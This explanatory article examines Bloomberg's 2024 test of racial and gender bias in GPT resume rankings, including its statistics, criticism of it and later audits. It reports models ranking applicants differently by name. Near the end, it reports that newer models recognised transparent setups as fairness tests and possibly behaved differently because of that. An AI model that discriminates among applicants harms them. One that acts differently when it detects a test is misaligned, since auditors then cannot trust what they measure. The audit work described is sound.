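# Bloomberg's 2024 test of racial bias in OpenAI's GPT when ranking job applicants

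## How Bloomberg designed the test

In March 2024 Bloomberg published "OpenAI's GPT Is a Recruiter's Dream Tool. Tests Show There's Racial Bias," an article about an experiment on racial and gender bias in GPT, the family of language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Three reporters, Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sets of eight near-identical resumes and asked the models to rank the candidates for a job. Each resume had a name that suggested a racial or ethnic group and a gender. The reporters found that some groups came first much less often than others, and that the pattern varied by job.

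The project grew out of an earlier Bloomberg investigation, which found that the image generator Stable Diffusion exaggerated stereotypes about race, gender and work. Some months later, according to *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, the Online Journalism Awards entry that won the reporters a prize for technology reporting, they noticed a "cottage industry" of services that helped HR vendors and recruiters interview and screen candidates with AI chatbots. GPT powered some of these tools. Bias in a model that many vendors build on could affect applicants at all of their customers, not just those whom one prejudiced recruiter screens. The reporters spent five months on the investigation.

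### The name-based audit

The method, a name-based audit, comes from labor economics. Researchers send out applications that are equal except for the name, then check whether the race or gender it suggests changes the outcome. Unequal hiring figures alone do not show that employers treat equal applicants differently, because employers know things about applicants that researchers cannot see.

The classic study of this kind is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with close to 5,000 invented resumes. They sent most ads four resumes, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one resume a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh.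 Resumes with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points. They estimated that a White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. The gap did not differ by a statistically significant amount across the occupations and industries they covered.

In earlier audits, researchers sent pairs of trained actors to interviews. Critics could always point to some difference between the two actors, or object that both knew the study's purpose. With paper resumes, researchers can put a Black name on a resume in one mailing and a White name on the same resume in the next, so over many mailings only the name can explain a gap in responses.

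Two decades later Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, usually eight per job, in pairs with one Black and one White name. About 25% of the applications with White names and 23% of those with Black names got a response within 30 days. After adjusting for the applicants' other characteristics, they estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because companies that favored men offset those that favored women.

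Tests of hiring software usually use these two gaps, 3.2 and 2.1 points, as the human baseline. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap in the second experiment lower, at 1.6 points, in comparisons of similar jobs within the same employer. These callback gaps are not directly comparable to gaps in Bloomberg's test, which measure differences in how often each group ranked first. An employer can call back every applicant or none, but only one of the eight applicants in a ranking can come first, so any increase in one group's share of first places reduces the share left for the others.

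### The experiment step by step

Yin and his colleagues described their work as a replication of a classic hiring discrimination study. The design of their test more closely resembles the 2022 experiment, which also used Fortune 500 companies, eight applicants per job, and names drawn partly from North Carolina records and the 2010 census.

Bloomberg's reporters first produced 800 demographically distinct names, 100 for each of eight groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women). A name counted as distinct if public records showed that most people with it belonged to one racial or ethnic group and one gender. The reporters drew on North Carolina voter registration records and US census data, according to the notes to their published code, *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024). With 100 names per group, the oddities of any single name should largely average out.

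The 800 names are less varied than their number suggests. Caren (2024), in *Measuring Bias in LLMs, Variant II*, reused the name files within days of the article and counted only 20 surnames for each racial group. Each surname therefore appears in about ten full names, and an unusual association with one surname would affect all of them. Some names also signal ethnicity mainly through the surname. The list includes Darnell Jackson and Katie Schwartz, but also Alex Barajas, whose first name gives little indication of ethnicity.

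Bloomberg next had GPT-4 generate eight resumes for each job, and the reporters edited them until they matched in educational background, length of experience and most recent job title. They also removed years of education, objectives and personal statements, presumably because dates hint at age and a statement can make one candidate sound better than another. *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Lerner's critique on the mock-interview platform interviewing.io, quotes the method at length and is the fullest public description of this stage outside the article. Bertrand and Mullainathan had started from the resumes of real job seekers, so Bloomberg's resumes were somewhat less realistic but more closely matched.

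The eight resumes were nearly identical, but one might still read better than the others. To keep this from favoring any group, the reporters drew one name from each group and randomly assigned the eight names to the resumes. Over many runs, every group should get the best-worded resume about equally often. Random assignment also addresses the concern that GPT-4 was judging text it had written, because any tendency to rank its own phrasing higher would help every group equally.

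The reporters then shuffled the order of the resumes because language models can show a position effect, favoring candidates based on where they appear in a list. If one group had always been listed first, an advantage from its position could have been mistaken for an effect of its names.

Finally, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked the candidates against real job descriptions from Fortune 500 companies for four jobs: HR specialist, software engineer, retail manager and financial analyst. The reporters repeated the ranking many times, for example 1,000 times for the HR job. Repetition matters because each run uses a new draw of names and order, and a single ranking of eight people shows almost nothing about how a model treats a group.

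The main measure was the top-rank rate, the share of rankings in which a group's resume came first. If GPT treated the eight groups equally, each would have a rate of 12.5%. This measure is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the other seven resumes ranked, which would matter to a recruiter who interviews the top three.

Bloomberg called the test "a simplified version of a typical HR workflow" that isolated names as a source of bias (quoted in FlowingData, *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings*, 2024). OpenAI objected that the set-up did not reflect how its customers use the models.

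### What a name can and cannot separate

Names can signal social class as well as race, because parents' income and education vary with the names they choose. A reader who marks down Latonya may be reacting to a guess about her class. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this with Massachusetts birth certificates. Among Black girls born in the state, 70.2% had mothers who had finished high school, but the average for the Black women's names in the experiment was 61.0%. Among White girls, the figure was 83.9% overall and 91.7% for the chosen names. Picking distinctive names had thus widened the class difference between the two sets.

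In all four combinations of race and gender, the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative, though never statistically significant. If class explained the callback gap, names associated with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each group. Kline and colleagues also could not detect an effect of the particular first name once they held race and sex fixed.

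Those checks concern human employers and may not apply to language models. A model learns from text in which individual names appear in particular settings, so it may have learned associations with age, class or region that an HR manager skimming a resume wouldn't think of. Bloomberg's design can therefore establish an effect of names, but not that race causes it. The names also represent only part of each group, so a Black applicant called Anne Baker might be treated differently from one with a name used in the test.

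The test also depends on whether the names signal race. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race behind each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that many respondents did not read as Black. Bloomberg did a roughly similar check on a model in a side analysis of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Texts that a model treats as similar get similar numbers. When the reporters ran the names through OpenAI's embedding model ADA-002 and compressed the results to points on a two-dimensional map, the names clustered by race.

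Caren reproduced the map with ADA-002 and two newer OpenAI embedding models. All three produced racial clusters with very few outliers, and much weaker grouping by gender. He suspected that surnames explained most of the clustering. A simple classifier could identify the racial group from the embeddings almost perfectly, but Caren put little weight on this because there were so few surnames that the classifier could have just learned them. The analysis makes it plausible that OpenAI's models pick up race from a name, but it cannot show that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 used that information in ranking, because ADA-002 is a separate model that did not rank any applicants.

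Bloomberg published its code and data, so anyone can check much of this. The repository holds the names, the edited resumes, the job descriptions, the ranking data by model, job and date, and a table of aggregated results. Four notebooks (documents that mix code with its output) cover how Bloomberg derived the names, the ranking, the statistical analysis and the embeddings. A reader with a paid OpenAI account can generate new rankings. Caren had to make a few changes before the embedding code would run. Lerner used the aggregated results to challenge the article's main conclusion.

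### Two yardsticks: the four-fifths rule and the p-value

If one group's top-rank rate is 11% and another's is 15%, whether that difference is large is a separate question from whether it is due to chance.

Bloomberg judged the size of gaps between groups by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law for spotting adverse impact. Adverse impact means a markedly lower selection rate for one protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the wording in effect when Bloomberg ran its test, published by the federal commission that enforces workplace discrimination law (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer interviews 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's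 rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the threshold. If the employer interviewed 42 women instead, the ratio would be 84%, which would not normally count as evidence of adverse impact.

Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. Chang, a Harvard law student who covered the Bloomberg test for the site OnLabor, described the rule as a threshold step toward a possible finding of discrimination. Bloomberg applied the rule to how often applicants were ranked first, which is not the same as how often they would be hired or interviewed.

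The rule's legal standing has weakened since. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. By October, the commission had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for adverse impact without the guidelines. The 80% ratio can still be used to measure how far apart two rates are, whatever its legal status.

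The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed by chance if the model treated all groups alike. If a model compares a candidate from group A with one from group B 20 times and A wins 14, the p-value is 0.12, because a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided about 12% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. If A wins 140 times out of 200, the same 70%, the p-value drops below one in a million. The four-fifths rule would flag both results, because B wins 43% as often as A in each. A high p-value does not prove equal treatment, since 20 comparisons may be too few to reveal a real bias.

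The two measures can disagree in a test like Bloomberg's. Suppose an unbiased sorter picks one of eight groups at random 1,000 times. Each group should be picked about 125 times, but the counts will vary, and the highest will typically be near 141 and the lowest near 109, a ratio of 77%. If the lowest group is compared with the highest, this sorter fails the four-fifths rule more often than not. Over 10,000 rankings, the typical extremes would be about 1,300 and 1,200, a ratio of 92%, and the sorter would pass easily.

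## What the rankings showed and whether chance could explain them

In Bloomberg's results, no group was at a disadvantage in every job. GPT ranked names distinct to Black Americans as the top candidate least often for the financial analyst and software engineer roles, and it seldom ranked men's names first for HR and retail. The evidence that these differences were more than chance is strong for GPT-3.5 in two of the four jobs and weak for GPT-4. The published figures for software engineers are inconsistent with each other.

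### Results by job

The largest gap the reporters described was for the financial analyst job. Names distinct to Asian women came first more than twice as often as those distinct to Black men, according to the reporters' Online Journalism Awards entry. The Business of Fashion, which covered the article that month, reported that the analyst result came from GPT-3.5 and that White men also tended to do well. According to ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace*, an Asian name came first in 32% of rankings. That figure presumably counts men and women together, in which case equal treatment would have given 25%.

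For the software engineer job, GPT ranked Black women first 11% of the time, "36% less frequently than the best-performing group," according to the article passage Chang quotes. This implies a rate of about 17% for the best-performing group. The passage doesn't specify the version of GPT.

The HR results followed gender more than race. According to a passage Lerner quotes, Hispanic women ranked first nearly twice as often as each of the four groups of men. Men also rarely ranked first for the retail job, and the reporters noted that women have historically dominated both professions. Chang quotes Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, who said that GPT matches historical patterns and so tends to reproduce existing workplace biases. This would explain why women led in HR, but not obviously why Hispanic women in particular did so well.

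The reporters also found "clear preferences" in GPT-4, which OpenAI had promoted as less biased. According to Lerner, they reported bias in every combination of job and model except GPT-4 ranking retail managers, or seven of the eight.

Some coverage overstated the findings. The Business of Fashion wrote that AI tools systematically disadvantaged racial minorities, but in Bloomberg's test Asian women did well in the analyst rankings and Hispanic women did well in the HR rankings.

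### The four-fifths rule with eight groups

The results for the software job fail the four-fifths rule. Black women's rate of being ranked first was 0.64 of the top group's, well below the threshold of 0.80. The other two headline results fall even further below it. For the HR job, each group of men ranked first only a little over half as often as Hispanic women. For the analyst job, Black men ranked first less than half as often as Asian women.

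With eight groups, however, even an unbiased sorter often fails this test, because the gap between the highest and lowest counts tends to grow with the number of groups. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make decisions about people, gives the expected gap as 2.847 standard deviations for eight equally treated groups, against 1.128 for two. For 1,000 rankings, the relevant standard deviation is the square root of the expected count of 125, about 11.2. (A single count varies slightly less, but each first place one group gains is lost by another, which widens the gap.) The highest and lowest counts should therefore differ by about 32, which gives the unbiased sorter's typical ratio of lowest to highest, 0.77. The ratio would fall below 0.80 about two-thirds of the time.

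Morla and colleagues found this problem in their own work. An earlier draft compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they read as a substantial disparity, but chance alone gives a ratio of about 2.25. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, had already shown that sampling error inflates many common summaries of group differences on average, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. These measures can show a disparity even when a model treats every group identically. After Lum and colleagues corrected for the inflation in a widely used dataset on incomes, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

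If Bloomberg's reporters judged each of the eight combinations of job and model by the four-fifths rule, an unbiased sorter would have failed the rule in about five of them on average, and in seven or more about one time in six.

An unbiased sorter would produce a ratio of 0.64 or lower only about 1% of the time, so the size of the failure still matters. With eight groups and 1,000 rankings, a cut-off near 0.68 would keep false alarms to the conventional 5%.

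Some researchers require statistical significance as well as a low ratio. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and a z-test comparing the two groups' selection rates gives a value of at least 1.96. This standard works well for two groups chosen in advance, but it doesn't help an analyst who first looks for the highest and lowest of eight. The unbiased sorter's typical counts of 141 and 109 give a z-value of about 2.2, so it would fail both parts of the standard.

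The regulation behind the four-fifths rule partly addresses the problem of small samples. Its text, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), lets agencies consider evidence from a longer period when an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable. A researcher testing a language model can get more data by running more rankings, without the years of waiting for applicants that an employer may face.

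### A chi-squared test of all eight groups

In April 2024 Lerner published a re-analysis of Bloomberg's aggregated results. She objected that the reporters had not tested for statistical significance, and ran a chi-squared goodness-of-fit test for each job and model. This test uses all eight counts at once, so nobody has to pick out the extremes. For each group, it takes the difference between the observed and expected counts, squares it and divides by the expected count. The eight results are then added together:

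χ² = Σ (observed − 125)² / 125

If every group came first exactly 125 times, the total would be zero. If the model treats all groups alike, the total averages 7 and exceeds 14.07 only 5% of the time. The average is one less than the number of groups because the eighth count follows from the other seven.

Lerner obtained these p-values:

| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
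| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |

GPT-3.5's rankings differed significantly from chance for the financial analyst and HR jobs but not for the other two, and GPT-4's did not for any of the four. With eight tests and no bias, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a third of the time. That cannot explain the two p-values reported as 0.0000, which means they were below 0.00005. Both are far below even the strict threshold of 0.00625, which corrects for the number of tests by dividing 0.05 by eight.

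Bloomberg's published findings support the same conclusion without Lerner's calculations. If one group comes first twice as often as another in 1,000 rankings, the chi-squared value is at least 25.6, however the other first places are divided, and the p-value is below 0.001. In the analyst rankings, Asian women came first more than twice as often as Black men. In the HR rankings, Hispanic women came first "nearly twice" as often as each of the four groups of men. If that means 1.8 times, the chi-squared value is above 40.

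Lerner wrote that there was "no evidence of racial bias in Bloomberg's data set", but her own table marks GPT-3.5 as biased for two of the four jobs. Her company, interviewing.io, has a stake in the question because it offers an alternative to resume screening. It runs anonymous mock interviews and connects strong performers with employers regardless of their resumes. In a separate test, Lerner had GPT-4 score several thousand engineers' LinkedIn profiles. The scores predicted interview performance barely better than chance, and GPT-4 overrated graduates of top schools. That test did not vary the names, so it cannot show whether race affected the scores.

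Lerner also went too far in treating a significant result as proof of racial bias, because the eight groups differ by gender as well as race, and a difference in either can raise the chi-squared value. In the HR rankings, women's lead over men may account for much of the result. Gender alone is a less convincing explanation for the analyst job, where White men did well and Black names came first least often.

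### What the non-significant results leave open

Lerner concluded from the non-significant results that there was no bias, but 1,000 rankings are too few to support that conclusion. If a model put one group first 10% of the time and each of the other seven about 12.9% of the time, the disparity would be large enough to fail the four-fifths rule, but a chi-squared test on 1,000 rankings would detect it only about a third of the time. With 10,000 rankings, the test would almost always detect it. Lerner conceded in a footnote that a sample of that size might reveal bias, though she thought the existing data ruled out extreme bias.

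In the same footnote she argued that GPT was less biased than human recruiters. She compared a drop of 1.5 percentage points for Black candidates in Bloomberg's data with the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues had estimated for large employers. The starting rates are too different to compare these drops directly. A drop of 2.1 points from a response rate of about 25% is a relative loss of roughly 8%, while a drop of 1.5 points is a relative loss of 12% if measured from the equal share of 12.5%.

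A test across eight groups can also miss a simple difference between men and women. The p-value of 0.22 for GPT-3.5 and retail managers corresponds to a chi-squared value of about 9.4. If gender accounted for all of that variation, a test of gender alone would give a p-value of about 0.002. Lerner's post reports no such test, so her result doesn't refute Bloomberg's statement that men seldom came first for the retail job.

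The GPT-4 results are weak evidence of bias at most. None of the four p-values is below 0.05, but three are below 0.25, when chance alone would produce one on average. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent tests, gives a joint p-value of about 0.11. Bloomberg's phrase "clear preferences" is therefore too strong, and so is Lerner's conclusion that GPT-4 showed no bias in any job.

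The rankings Bloomberg published may hold more information than the top-rank rate captures, since it uses only the first place in each ranking. Morla and colleagues use a test that could draw on the other places by comparing the groups' average ranks. They shuffle the group labels within each set of matched applications 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled data have a gap between group averages at least as large as the real one. In their own data, the test detected four small effects in hiring that the spread between groups did not reveal.

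### A mismatch in the software engineer figures

The rates that Bloomberg reported for software engineers do not fit Lerner's p-values for that job. In 1,000 rankings, 11% and 17.2% correspond to about 110 first places for Black women and 172 for the best group, compared with 125 for each of the eight groups under an equal split. Black women's shortfall of 15 adds 15²/125, or 1.8, to the chi-squared value, and the best group's surplus of 47 adds 17.7. The other six groups share the remaining 718 first places and together add at least 1.4.

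The total is about 20.8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. Rounding could lower the total, since "11%" might have been 10.5% and "36%" might have been 35.5%, but it would still be at least 15, above the threshold of 14.07. Lerner's p-value of 0.47 for GPT-3.5 corresponds to a total of only about 6.6.

Bloomberg may have been describing GPT-4. Lerner gives two p-values for GPT-4 and software engineers, 0.1658 in her table and 0.2442 in her text, and does not explain the difference. They correspond to chi-squared values of about 10.4 and 9.1, still well below the 15 that the rates require. Pooling the two models doesn't resolve the mismatch either, because the same rates in 2,000 rankings would require a value of at least 30, and the pooled value cannot exceed the sum of the two models' values, about 17.

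Fewer rankings would lower the chi-squared value, but the number would have to be below about 440. Chang reports that the team ran the experiment 1,000 times, and Lerner's expected count of 125 per group for this job implies the same number. A difference in grouping also seems unlikely, because Lerner used the same eight race and gender codes as the notes to Bloomberg's repository.

The numbers would fit better if the 36% figure was misworded and meant that the best group came first 36% more often than Black women, rather than that Black women came first 36% less often than the best group. The best group's rate would then be about 15%, and the chi-squared value could be as low as 6.8, or slightly lower with rounding. This would agree with Lerner's result for GPT-3.5. The ratio of Black women's rate to the best group's would be 0.74, which still fails the four-fifths rule, but an unbiased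 sorter would produce a ratio that low about a quarter of the time.

The repository's notes don't confirm this explanation, and the cause remains unknown. According to the notes, Bloomberg sorted the ranking data by model, job and date of collection, so the article and the re-analysis could also have used different batches. Lerner may also have made an error, as her two GPT-4 values suggest.

Lerner wrote that she asked Bloomberg for its data and a clarification of its findings before publication. She offered to retract her criticism if the reporters had used a different significance test. Her post doesn't mention a reply. The reporters' Online Journalism Awards entry cites the analyst and HR results, the two with strong statistical evidence, and leaves out the software figure.

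## What later experiments found

Other researchers also found that GPT-3.5 responded to applicants' names, but they disagreed about which groups it favored. Most tests of newer models found either small gaps favoring women and Black applicants or no detectable gap. The most detailed test of rankings by current models found no effect of race or gender distinguishable from chance, and it raised doubts about whether Bloomberg's design would still work.

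### Other tests of GPT-3.5

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) took inspiration from Bloomberg's article for *The Silicon Ceiling* and thanked Yin and Alba for help with the design, so their study is not a fully independent check. They had GPT-3.5 score resumes from 1 to 100 instead of ranking them. They put 32 different names on one resume for each of ten occupations and repeated each request 50 times under each of three prompts, which gave 48,000 scores.

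When the prompt asked for an overall rating, GPT-3.5 scored White names 1.1 points higher than Asian names, 0.9 points higher than Black names and 0.8 points higher than Hispanic names. When the prompt asked how likely the model was to interview or hire the candidate, its answers did not differ significantly by race. The interview estimates slightly favored the minority groups.

Ranking can magnify small differences in scores, so a gap of 0.9 points out of 100 may matter more than it seems to beside Bloomberg's results. Scores in the rating test had a standard deviation of about 5 points. Suppose eight candidates get normally distributed scores with that much variation, and one of them averages 0.9 points less than the other seven. That candidate would come first about 9.6% of the time, and each of the others about 12.9%. The ratio of those rates is 0.74, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths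 rule. A gap of about two points would make the candidate half as likely to come first as each of the others.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to write resumes for people applying for jobs in the United States, giving it only a name each time. Of the 80 resumes for Asian names, 15 included both work and education in Asia, and three of the 80 for Hispanic names included both in Mexico. None of the resumes for White or Black names mentioned work or education abroad. Women's resumes listed less work experience than men's, and the gap was about 16 months among White names. The model associated names with stereotypes, but this doesn't show that those stereotypes would affect how it judges a finished resume.

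A much larger test suggested that race affected men and women differently. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They generated about 361,000 resumes for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly drawn work histories, education and skills, and had GPT-3.5 score them from 0 to 100. Compared with similar White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The overall gap between Black and White applicants was only 0.07 points, so a test that compared only racial averages would have missed most of these differences.

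These differences matter most near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would advance. Compared with White men, the chance of advancing would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 higher for White women and 1.4 lower for Black men.

In 2025 An and colleagues published results for five models, adding GPT-4o and one model each from Google, Anthropic and Meta. All five scored women higher than men. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers first wrote that most of the models scored Black men lower than White men, but later wrote that all five did.

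An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave low scores to Black men, which fits Bloomberg's result for financial analysts, and high scores to women, which fits its HR result. But in their study GPT-3.5 favored women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, while in Bloomberg's test the pattern changed with the job.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found the opposite racial pattern from Armstrong and colleagues. They took 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race or gender. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and six other models rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held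 when the researchers supplied only resumes, and when they replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. This is more direct evidence than Bloomberg's embedding analysis that such models infer race from an application.

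### A reversal in newer models

Gao and colleagues compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They showed each model one applicant at a time for a real entry-level job and asked it to answer yes or no on whether the applicant should get a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

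GPT-3.5 called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, a gap similar to those in experiments with human employers. Because it advanced about 91% of applicants, this gap meant that it rejected applicants with Black names roughly a quarter more often. The ratio of the two selection rates was still about 0.98, so the result would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

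None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favored White names. Nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after correcting for the number of models. GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the training developers use to shape a model's behavior, after it has learned from large amounts of text, first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is the only 2023 model they tested, and one model isn't enough to establish what was typical of its generation. Gaebler and colleagues' results also count against a simple reversal, because the models they tested, including two older versions of Claude, already generally favored minority applicants. Gao and colleagues didn't test GPT-4,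 so their results can't confirm or refute Bloomberg's findings about that model.

Names may still have influenced individual decisions even when the callback gap was near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5. GPT-5.4-mini favored the applicant with the Black name in 904 of its 1,775 pairs and the applicant with the White name in 871, so the differences nearly canceled out. Some of the differences may be random variation between runs.

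### How the task affects the result

The results for gender are harder to reconcile. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points. That sits awkwardly with Bloomberg's HR result, in which women came out ahead, and with the scores that An and colleagues collected. The four later tests of GPT-3.5 compare as follows:

| Test | Task | Result by race | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
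| Armstrong and colleagues | Score from 1 to 100 | White names higher under one of three prompts | No significant difference |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men lower and Black women higher than White men | Women higher |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate from 1 to 5 | Minority applicants higher | Women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no | White names higher | Men higher |

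The gender results may differ because each test drew the line between success and failure at a different point. When a model advances 91% of applicants, the callback gap depends on who is among the 9% it rejects, whereas Bloomberg's top-rank rate depends on who comes first out of eight. If women's scores varied more than men's, women could be overrepresented in both groups, and both results could be right. None of these studies tested that for GPT-3.5.

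The mix of jobs may also matter. Bloomberg reported four jobs separately, while Gao and colleagues averaged over about 6,000 job postings, which could hide an advantage for women in HR. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because An and colleagues found that women scored higher in both kinds of job. The researchers also used different names and different releases of GPT-3.5.

Experiments also differ in whether the model judges candidates alone or side by side. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an audit by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and a Llama model preferred women when choosing among job candidates, but assigned them lower salaries than equally qualified men when considering one person at a time. The two tests differed in both the task and the number of candidates, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

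Lukk varied these features separately in a test where fourteen models judged appeals for charitable help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Black claimants had no advantage, and Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind White claimants. These effects are very small, but their direction depended on the format.

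The models also behaved differently when the comparison was obvious. Most models split $10,000 equally almost every time when dividing it among people whose appeals differed only in the name. When the appeals also described different situations, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The models may have recognized the first version as a bias test, or they may have split the money equally because the otherwise identical appeals gave them no reason not to.

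According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues found in 14.8 million prompts that using different cues for the same racial group could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

### Rankings by current models

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

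The rankings came in two main versions. In the transparent version, which is close to Bloomberg's design, the four applications were identical except for names that signaled four different racial groups. In the disguised version, the applications also differed in quality. Each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position across the full set of lists, so the researchers could still isolate the effect of the names.

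The researchers planned 36 comparisons. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in three domains and three formats. With that many tests, about two would appear statistically significant by chance. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, about half the difference Lukk had found for aid. The difference in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points.

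In the transparent version, the models tied all four candidates every time. They also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. The ties don't rule out a preference either, because a tie is the obvious answer when the applications are identical and ties are allowed.

The models also usually recognized these comparisons as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. The models identified the transparent version as a test of fairness or bias 100% of the time when given a list of options, and 89% of the time when they had to answer in their own words.

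The disguise seems to have worked, although the list of options made the models appear to recognize the tests more often than they did. With the list, the models labeled 70% of the disguised rankings as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of control rankings that contained no racial or gender comparison. When they answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised rankings as fairness tests, and none of the applications they had judged one at a time.

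The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are too imprecise to show that the effect of order was really larger.

The direction of the position effect also varies between tests. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb had four open-weight models compare resumes of known quality and found that candidates listed later had an advantage. Two of the models picked the stronger of two resumes less than half the time when it came first.

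### Repeating Bloomberg's test today

If Bloomberg's reporters repeated their test on current models and allowed ties, they might get eight-way ties that revealed nothing about race or gender. This is uncertain because Bloomberg's resumes were closely matched but worded differently, and Vohra and Ravikiran tested only identical applications and applications of clearly different quality.

Forbidding ties could also make an effect of names look smaller. A model that rated the candidates equally would still have to order them, and might do so by their position in the list. Bloomberg shuffled the list, so this would not favor any group, but it could bring each group's top-rank rate closer to the equal share of 12.5%. Suppose position alone decided half the rankings, and a group came first in 10% of the rest. Its overall top-rank rate would be 11.25%, which is 1.25 percentage points below the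 equal share instead of 2.5. Detecting the smaller gap would take about four times as many rankings.

A disguised test avoids some of these problems, but the names must be carefully balanced across stronger and weaker applications. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent penalty for Black names of 0.32 standard deviations after they reworded the instructions. The penalty disappeared once they accounted for the Black names being on weaker applications. Bloomberg guarded against this error by assigning names at random.

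The study detected no racial gap in rankings, but its original hiring data could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.25 positions in a list of four. After seeing that result, the researchers collected additional hiring rankings, four times as many as in the original set. The combined data made a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions unlikely. They did not collect more lending or triage rankings, which could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 and 0.23 positions, respectively.

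Even the tighter limit for hiring doesn't rule out the kind of bias that Bloomberg's design was suited to find. A slight preference for a name can decide the order of nearly identical applications, even if it is too weak to outweigh a clear difference in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their result doesn't cover rankings without ties, so current models could still use names as a tiebreaker.

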